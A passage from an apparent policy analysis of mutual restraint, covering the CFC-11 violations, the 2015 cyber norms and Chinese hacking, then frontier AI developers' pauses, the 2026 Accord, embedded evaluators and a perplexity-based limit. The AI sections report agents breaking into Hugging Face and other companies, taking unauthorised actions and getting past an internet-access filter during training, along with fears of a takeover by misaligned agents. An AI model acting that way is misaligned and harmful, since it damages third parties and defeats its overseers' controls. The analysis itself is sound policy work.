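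Reporters and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then traced part of the rise using frequent air samples from stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blows from China, these samples carry traces of what factories there have released. Rigby and colleagues combined the readings with models of the wind to work out where the gas came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

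China's government inspected foam makers and shut down illegal producers. Two studies published in 2021 found that emissions had fallen again. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017 and back to their earlier level. The extra CFC-11 in foam will leak out for decades, but neither team expected it to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by much.

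The detection lag was about five years, which would be far too long in most military agreements. The delay did limited damage here because the ozone layer changes slowly and the violators had gained only cheaper foam, which didn't stop other countries from responding. The other members also didn't have to punish China, because the violators were companies that the Chinese government could close once the measurements were public. China had also accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund in 1999 to end CFC production, so tolerating the factories would have been embarrassing and might have put future payments at risk. The source of the rest of the global increase has not been established, partly because large areas of the world have no stations near enough to trace emissions.

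### Cheap restraint

For the United States, giving up CFCs may have been a case of what Oye calls Harmony rather than a dilemma. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), who sets out these figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, adds that the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had acted alone.

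Other governments calculated differently. European governments with large chemical industries resisted deep cuts until late in the negotiations, and the poorer countries that held out for the fund evidently expected restraint to cost them money. Substitutes were also cheap partly because of regulation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when limits seemed unlikely, and resumed it when they became likely again. A firm deadline then guaranteed a market for any substitutes chemists found. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce them as well.

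The trade ban and the fund could bring in reluctant countries because giving up CFCs cost less than losing an export market and little enough for donors to cover. Even so, CFCs were slightly cheaper than a legal substitute, which was enough to tempt some foam makers in Shandong and Hebei to use them.

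## Restraint norms in cyberspace

Identifying who has broken into a computer network is much harder than photographing a missile silo by satellite or detecting a banned gas in air samples. Governments have still tried to agree on what their hackers should leave alone, and they reached two of the main agreements a few months apart in 2015. One was a set of voluntary norms negotiated at the United Nations. The other was a promise between the American and Chinese presidents not to steal business secrets by hacking.

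### What states agreed in 2015

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains eleven norms accepted by experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Three of them are prohibitions. A state should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, or stop it from serving the public. It should not attack another country's computer emergency teams, which repair the damage after an intrusion, or use its own teams to attack others. It also should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts.

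Most of the other norms call for states to help others, for example by reporting software flaws or answering another country's request for assistance. One calls for them to consider the wider context of an incident and the difficulty of attribution (establishing who was responsible).

According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on members to follow it. But the norms are not binding, and the experts wrote that the norms do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows. The infrastructure norm covers only activity "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can also consider itself compliant.

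Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their understanding on 25 September 2015. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) states that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) affirms the same principle. The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year. The understanding did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

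Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. If so, the promise required no change in US behavior, and the United States needed a threat other than resuming such spying if China cheated. On the day of the announcement, Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, reported that Obama was threatening sanctions on Chinese hackers who continued. The arrangement was therefore closer to a demand backed by a penalty than to an exchange of concessions between rivals.

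### Did the theft stop?

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) has the most detailed public data. The American security company studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It recorded 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 into American networks. The monthly count fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a copy of a Washington Post article. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

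But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's effort to bring the army's scattered hacking units under central control and his campaign against corruption, which targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Officers who had been hacking companies for private profit would have had to stop. American intelligence officials largely agreed with this explanation, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

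American pressure was growing at the same time. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and in September newspapers reported that he was preparing to use them against China. FireEye saw a further drop in Chinese hacking shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment.

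The agreement can't have caused the first year of the decline. The dates help less in separating the effects of military reform and American pressure, since both were under way in 2014. They also can't show whether theft would have risen again after September 2015 without the agreement. FireEye's Kevin Mandia, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, thought all the influences had helped. A senior American official was not yet ready to say that China was complying fully.

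The counts have weaknesses too. FireEye could see only some networks, mainly those of its customers, and its counts would have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. Its totals also included political and military spying, which the agreement allowed. After September 2015, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases they stole passwords or installed back doors (hidden ways to return later), but FireEye did not see them take any data.

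One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them. Such software could help an aircraft manufacturer or an air force. FireEye noted that this kind of theft can't be reliably classified without knowing who ends up using the data. So a victim could know exactly what the hackers took and still not know whether China had broken its promise.

In December 2018 the United States charged two alleged members of the hacking group APT10, saying they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The group had allegedly broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems, and through them into clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, called this a violation of the 2015 commitment. Britain's foreign secretary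 accused China of breaking similar promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

The earlier charges were against army officers. If both sets of allegations are true, some of the work may have moved from the army to the intelligence service, which fits a reorganisation better than a lasting decision to stop stealing. No court had tested the evidence, and American police could not reach the two men. The American government had also planned sanctions on Chinese organisations that benefited from the hacks, but Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*, a copy of a press report, says the government held back to avoid upsetting trade talks. So three years after Obama's threat, his successor was unwilling to carry out a similar one.

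### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Security Magazine reported that on 24 May 2023 security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had entered critical infrastructure networks. In February 2024 the agencies published a fuller account, which listed communications, energy, transport and water among the affected sectors (NSA, 2024). Some of the networks were in Guam, an American island in the western Pacific with large military bases.

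Chinese state-sponsored hackers had been inside some U.S. critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. They used valid accounts and "living off the land", which means using tools already installed on a system instead of malicious software that a scanner might recognise.

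CISA, the American agency for infrastructure security, and its partners had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war with the United States. They based this partly on the group's targets, which did not fit ordinary espionage. A water company, for instance, has few secrets that would justify years of work.

The United States responded by deleting the group's malware from thousands of internet-connected devices that the hackers had hijacked to reach their targets (Stars and Stripes, 2024). The hackers lost equipment and had to find new routes, and companies learned from the published warnings what to look for. These setbacks were minor for a state that, if the agencies are right, had gained a way to disrupt its rival's infrastructure in wartime.

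Salt Typhoon refers to a separate set of intrusions into telephone and internet companies. GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks* describes a warning from the United States and allies, including Canada, Japan and New Zealand, about Chinese-backed campaigns to gain long-term access to telecommunications, government and military networks. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company over Salt Typhoon.

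Neither campaign clearly broke the UN norm on infrastructure, which covers damage and disruption. The agencies described one as spying and the other as preparation for an attack. New START limited preparation by capping empty missile launchers as well as loaded ones, but the UN norms contain nothing comparable. A state can install everything it needs to turn off a rival's electricity and still claim to be complying until it uses it.

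### A permanent forum at the United Nations

Between 2004 and 2025 the UN discussed cyber security through temporary bodies, first six groups of experts and then two working groups open to all members. The second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after four years of talks. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, considers its main achievement to be the agreement to create a permanent body, the first of its kind at the UN. The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

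The new Global Mechanism covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences. It will meet every year and hold a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. It is a forum for discussion, and its five subjects do not include investigating or punishing violations.

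Members of the Global Mechanism elected a chair in March 2026 but could not agree on an agenda or on who should help lead the working sessions. Iran and Russia wanted the agenda to follow the agreed mandate more closely, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that consensus decision-making could stall the new body if members took consensus to require unanimity.

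The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session from 20 to 24 July. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information-security association, emphasises Russia's call for legally binding agreements. These would probably change little, since Scharre and Lamberth found that legal status had little effect on whether arms agreements held. Violations of a binding rule against hacking would be as hard to prove as violations of a voluntary one. Russia also wanted to improve the directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident, a more modest measure that could prevent a misunderstanding. Two specialist groups were scheduled to meet next, from 7 to 11 December.

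### How hacking fits the five conditions

In the simplest repeated-game model, a patient actor with the standard payoffs would comply even if defection took five years to detect. But that model assumes that the other parties eventually identify the defector with certainty and then stop cooperating for good, and victims of hacking can rarely count on either.

Investigators infer who was responsible for a hack from clues such as the hackers' tools, working hours and language settings. FireEye wrote that it never finds a "smoking gun", and hackers can plant some of these clues to incriminate somebody else. China dismissed the accusations of 2013 as groundless. The governments that have publicly accused it are the United States and its allies, and no neutral body has the job of checking their evidence. Hacking often resembles the laboratory games in which cooperation fell because players could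 not tell who had defected.

One reason is that so many people can hack. The Chinese groups alone include military units, contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, and FireEye doubted that the government directed all of them equally. A government may be unable to stop some of these people, or may pretend to be. The norm about territory was meant to make states responsible for hackers within their borders, but it applies only if they know what the hackers are doing. The 2015 understanding has the same gap, since it covers only theft that a government "knowingly" supports.

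Each theft usually brings a limited gain and rarely decides the contest. This should favour restraint, because the victim can still respond after a long delay. But the operations are cheap, and the expected penalty is low. If a stolen design is worth $10 million and the thief has a one-in-five chance of being identified, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make the theft unprofitable. Criminal charges do little harm to an intelligence service if its officers never travel to a country that would arrest them.

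Access to a rival's infrastructure, by contrast, is worth little in peacetime and a great deal in the first days of a war, when a blackout could delay the rival's troops. An agreement not to use that access would be hardest to keep then, as a cartel's agreement is during a boom, and a state that expected war might care little about future dealings anyway.

Rival states hack one another constantly, so they have many chances to respond to each other's behaviour, but they have no agreed way to weigh one act against another. A petrol station can match a rival's price cut to the penny, but nobody knows how many stolen designs justify the removal of malware from a thousand devices. The two sides also disagree about what should count. After Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American spying in 2013, Chinese state media called the United States hypocritical.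 American officials considered spying for national security legitimate and theft to benefit companies illegitimate, but China could reply that this rule permitted the kind of spying the United States was good at.

No one enforces these norms either, since China, Russia and the United States can each veto action by the UN Security Council. The nearest substitute is for the victim to impose sanctions, but these also hurt the victim, as the American government recognised in 2018. Barrett found that treaties have the same problem of credible punishment.

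The norms have made joint accusations somewhat easier. Rosenstein said China's conduct departed from international norms of responsible behaviour, and other governments can repeat such a charge without relying on American law. But the accusations did not prevent later intrusions, and their effect on a government's reputation is hard to measure.

### Restraint from destructive attacks

This record may give too gloomy a picture, because it consists mostly of theft and spying. Some cyber conflict researchers argue that states do hold back where it matters most. In their view, rivals tacitly understand that they may spy on each other's infrastructure but should not break it in peacetime. Volt Typhoon is evidence both for and against this view. The hackers had access to some networks for at least five years, and American agencies warned of what the hackers might do in a crisis but did not report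 that they had damaged anything.

Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for this restraint. A country that lost its electricity could respond with missiles or sanctions as well as hacking. The attacker would also be easier to identify, since a major attack would probably happen during a political crisis with an obvious suspect. The UN norms could reinforce the restraint by showing states where the limit is, as a clear rule does in a stag hunt.

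Restraint has been weaker towards countries with less power to retaliate. In December 2015, five months after the experts' report appeared, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Germany's restraint in using gas during the Second World War was also weaker towards those less able to retaliate.

Much of this restraint is therefore deterrence, which would operate without any agreement. Some of it may be waiting rather than restraint. A state that plans to disrupt a rival's railways during a war has good reason to leave them running until then, because using its secret access would reveal it and let the victim close the gap. Outsiders can't distinguish a government that has accepted a limit from one that is waiting. Still, roughly as the five conditions predict, states hold back more from destructive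 attacks, which victims would notice at once and could punish severely, than from theft, which may stay hidden for years.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A promise not to build dangerous AI could fail for the same reasons as a promise not to hack. An AI model is software, and much of the work on it looks the same from outside whether its purpose is civilian or military. Researchers can also improve their methods in secret, and, as Scharre and Lamberth pointed out, people disagree about what counts as AI.

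Training a model at the frontier, however, requires more than a few skilled people with laptops. It takes a cluster of chips that is relatively easy to find, as Daley noted, and hacking requires nothing comparable. Few companies can train such models, and the chips they need are scarce and come from a small number of manufacturers. These differences change the answers to several of the five conditions:

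| | Hacking by states | Training frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of defection | Often hidden for years | Large data centres are visible, but their use is not |
| Capable actors | Many states, contractors and criminals | A small number of companies |
| Gain from moving alone | Usually limited, except in war | Possibly a lasting lead |
| Future dealings | Constant, but with no agreed unit of retaliation | Continue unless one side wins outright |
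| Enforcer | None between states | A government for companies under its law, none between states |

AI development is easier to monitor than cyber operations and involves fewer parties. But a country could recover from most thefts it discovered five years late, while a secret AI programme might have won a decisive lead long before then. If the parties to an AI agreement had a year or less to respond, as in Gan's main example, they would need to detect violations much faster than Western agencies detected Volt Typhoon. Checks on chips and buildings could detect violations that quickly only in programmes that still need a lot of hardware.

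Hacking could also undermine an AI agreement directly. Training a model may require a data centre that satellites can see, but the finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. A country could keep its promise not to train more powerful models and steal one from a rival instead. It would still need chips to run the stolen model, but it would avoid the training run that inspectors were looking for. The 2015 understanding would cover such a theft only if it was meant to help companies, so stealing a model for the armed forces would not break it.

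## What AI developers have done when asked to hold back

AI companies made joint safety promises at the White House in 2023, and a larger group made more at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most of the promises were about releasing models responsibly, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In Seoul, companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. But each company set its own threshold, so a company that feared falling behind could choose one it was unlikely to reach.

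Some companies then made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets safeguard requirements for two levels of danger. A model rated High, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical, which could open new routes, also needs them during development. The update lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

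This clause resembles the escalator clause of 1930, which let a navy exceed its limits if an outsider built more ships. OpenAI's clause is a weak deterrent, because a developer that neglects safety loses little when OpenAI relaxes its rules. It mainly protects OpenAI from being the only one to hold back.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, but Anthropic would no longer have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

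Both companies have also said they would accept shared limits. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called for frontier developers to agree on safety principles and said the whole field might need to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a joint pause. Fudan University analyzed the proposal and concluded that it could work only if both American and Chinese laboratories took part.

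### Pauses after accidents

The first actual pauses followed accidents. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one of them, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

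OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. By 28 September OpenAI had halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI also moved engineers to security work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

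None of these pauses depended on a rival doing the same, and the companies had strong reasons of their own for them. A developer whose models break into other businesses risks lawsuits and lost customers, and it can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its training for weeks and survive, which was hard to know beforehand, but they don't show that it would keep an agreement with its competitors to stop training a model that was working well.

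### The September appeal and the Accord

On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would give researchers time to reduce the danger greatly.

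Amodei's plan has three steps, and only the first is unilateral. Anthropic promised at once to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination could be illegal. In the third, governments would coordinate internationally. Amodei did not offer to slow Anthropic's training if nobody else joined.

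Other chief executives answered within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details still needed to be worked out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said refusing would show they wanted regulation for their own benefit.

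Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer on evaluators and said it didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But the companies had agreed only on a general direction, not on how fast to move. The agreement did not yet specify what any company had to stop doing, so none of them could break it.

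On 29 September the heads or presidents of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train frontier models:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
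- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may train a more capable model. The Accord also creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both claim compliance after very different checks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Its most useful provision for mutual restraint may be the promise to meet regularly and set standards, much as cartels did through trade associations.

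The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the Accord, with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google. Musk's company had released Grok 4.6 in August, before he endorsed pacing. Meta delayed a Muse model, and Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns, but ETV Bharat reported in September that he had also implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

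### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out the first step of Amodei's plan in October. It gave office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams have to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

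Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and in the lowest, an evaluator investigates one narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies also choose who reviews them. The AI blogger Zvi thinks the original commitment was excellent but that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier developer because they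 would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts them with the large resident teams that examine big banks.

METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets that may have to stay out of public reports. Even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

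This secrecy could help an agreement between rivals. An evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to a limit without telling its competitors how its models work, much as New START's inspectors counted warheads that remained covered. That would reduce the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. But evaluators would need an agreed limit to check, and companies would have to let them see enough of the training to detect a violation.

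### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to define such a limit. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. AI models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

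−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave each a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores that OpenAI published for its own models. The third column converts each score into the probability that a model typically gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

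| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to pass an agreed score until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read the reasoning a model writes out while solving a problem. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in basic training methods, too quickly for safety research to keep up. Altman backed the idea and called for agreement on common limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry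 AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

The measure has the advantage of applying before a model is released or even fully trained, when a developer can still stop. It also doesn't depend on which dangerous abilities testers have thought to look for. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at each level.

However, scores from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI's come from its own private code, which other companies can't use as a test. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with the logarithms adding up to −900 for each. If one company divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their models score 0.90 and 0.75. That gap is nearly twice the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

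Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this problem, but companies would still need a common test text that none of them had used in training. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other developers' scores aren't available, so outsiders can't make even a rough comparison.

A more serious flaw is that a model can improve without its perplexity falling. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses. For instance, letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies towards longer reasoning and better use of tools, as the 1922 limits on battleships pushed navies towards big cruisers. Pachocki also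 wants to use other measurements, presumably for this reason.

He did not suggest a first limit or a date. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said the scores weren't directly comparable between companies. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the proposal. Still, OpenAI had given its competitors information that frontier developers usually guard, without asking for theirs first.

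### The measures of 30 November

Eight days later Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This was the first slowdown by a leading developer that the developer did not attribute to an accident. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights, the files that determine how a model behaves, and to improve the model's alignment. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

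Anthropic also adopted a waiting rule. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Amodei called the rule an experiment and that he wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The rule is directed at recursive self-improvement, but it restricts Anthropic only modestly. Researchers can still use the previous model during the two weeks, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it.

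OpenAI published its own appeal the same day, asking for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people and for developers to prove that their safeguards work before they pass each new threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to keep publishing its perplexity scores. The company also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

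Anthropic had delayed its own training without waiting for others, while OpenAI's limits would bind it only once others accepted them. By the end of November the companies had held back unilaterally in several ways, but no two had agreed to forgo a particular model or level of capability if the other did too. The closest they had come was the exchange of promises on evaluators, which concerns the checking an agreement would need but doesn't slow development.

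### What competitors can see

Competitors can see when a rival releases a product, but they usually can't see what it is training. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Outsiders also can't verify Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original schedule and, as Tech Trenches points out, won't be able to tell when pre-training begins.

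A rival that watches only for product launches can learn of a new model months late. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. If Anthropic had told nobody about the model, such a rival would have learned of it about four months late. Companies can be just as slow to disclose accidents. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google reported this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, according to KTVU.

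OpenAI has begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up its own research, and argues that all companies should have to report their progress towards self-improvement. Voluntary figures help rivals set expectations, but a company that meant to cheat could stop publishing or choose a flattering measure. Embedded evaluators would make the figures more credible if companies let them check the underlying data and report quickly.

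### How much a lead is worth

Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind. Five of the companies that signed the Accord train frontier models, few enough to know one another. In the simple cartel model, five equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.8 to sustain an agreement, which a patient business would easily meet. But when rivals are this close, even a short delay can change who leads, and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

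A lead probably has commercial value, though the value of a single month is hard to estimate. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

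The stock market's reaction was less worrying. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning news of the delay appeared. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. But investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. OpenAI put off its own listing until at least 2027. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

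Restraint can also benefit a company directly. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell this to the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, restraint helps a company recruit, which raises S, the prisoner's dilemma payoff for holding back when the other player does not.

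But Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that a company can set an example from second place, so the strategy doesn't justify racing for first. Recruitment may be enough to reward a company for letting evaluators in, but is much less likely to compensate for giving up a model that competitors are about to release.

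Amodei also argues that a speed limit on self-improvement would sacrifice little strategic advantage if it only slowed progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast. That depends on how long one side can break the limit unnoticed. Suppose a company that complies doubles its research speed every six months and one that cheats doubles it every four. After four months, the cheating company is about 26% faster. After a year, it is working at eight times its original speed, while the other is working at four times. Companies would therefore have little temptation to cheat if others could detect it within months, but much more if detection took longer.

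### Whether the companies expect later rounds

Companies that release several models a year, sell to the same customers and meet to discuss standards have many chances to respond to one another. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed rather than a race with a single winner. If its rivals expect that outcome, they have a reason to protect their future dealings with one another.

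The same companies also predict a sudden acceleration. If Pachocki is right about 2027, a company that reaches the new training methods first might gain a lead that others can't close. In the repeated-game model, even a very patient player defects if one round of cheating is likely enough to bring a permanent win. Nobody knows how likely that is in AI. But if executives come to believe the next round could decide the contest, they will find an agreement hardest to keep when they most want its protection.

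Safety concerns can also be a reason to continue. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki wrote in September that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A company that believes its rivals are building dangerous systems may see its own training as protection, much as a navy may see its cruisers as defensive. Each company's defensive work then gives the others another reason to continue.

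### Marketing, or restraint that costs something

Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating danger for commercial gain since before the 2026 appeals. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that Sacks accused one of its co-founders of "regulatory capture", or using public rules to hold off competitors. Albergotti, who had covered technology companies for years, disagreed and thought Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. Many employees evidently share their concern. One copy of the July appeal, Pacing the Frontier, had 533 signatures from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, but only 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

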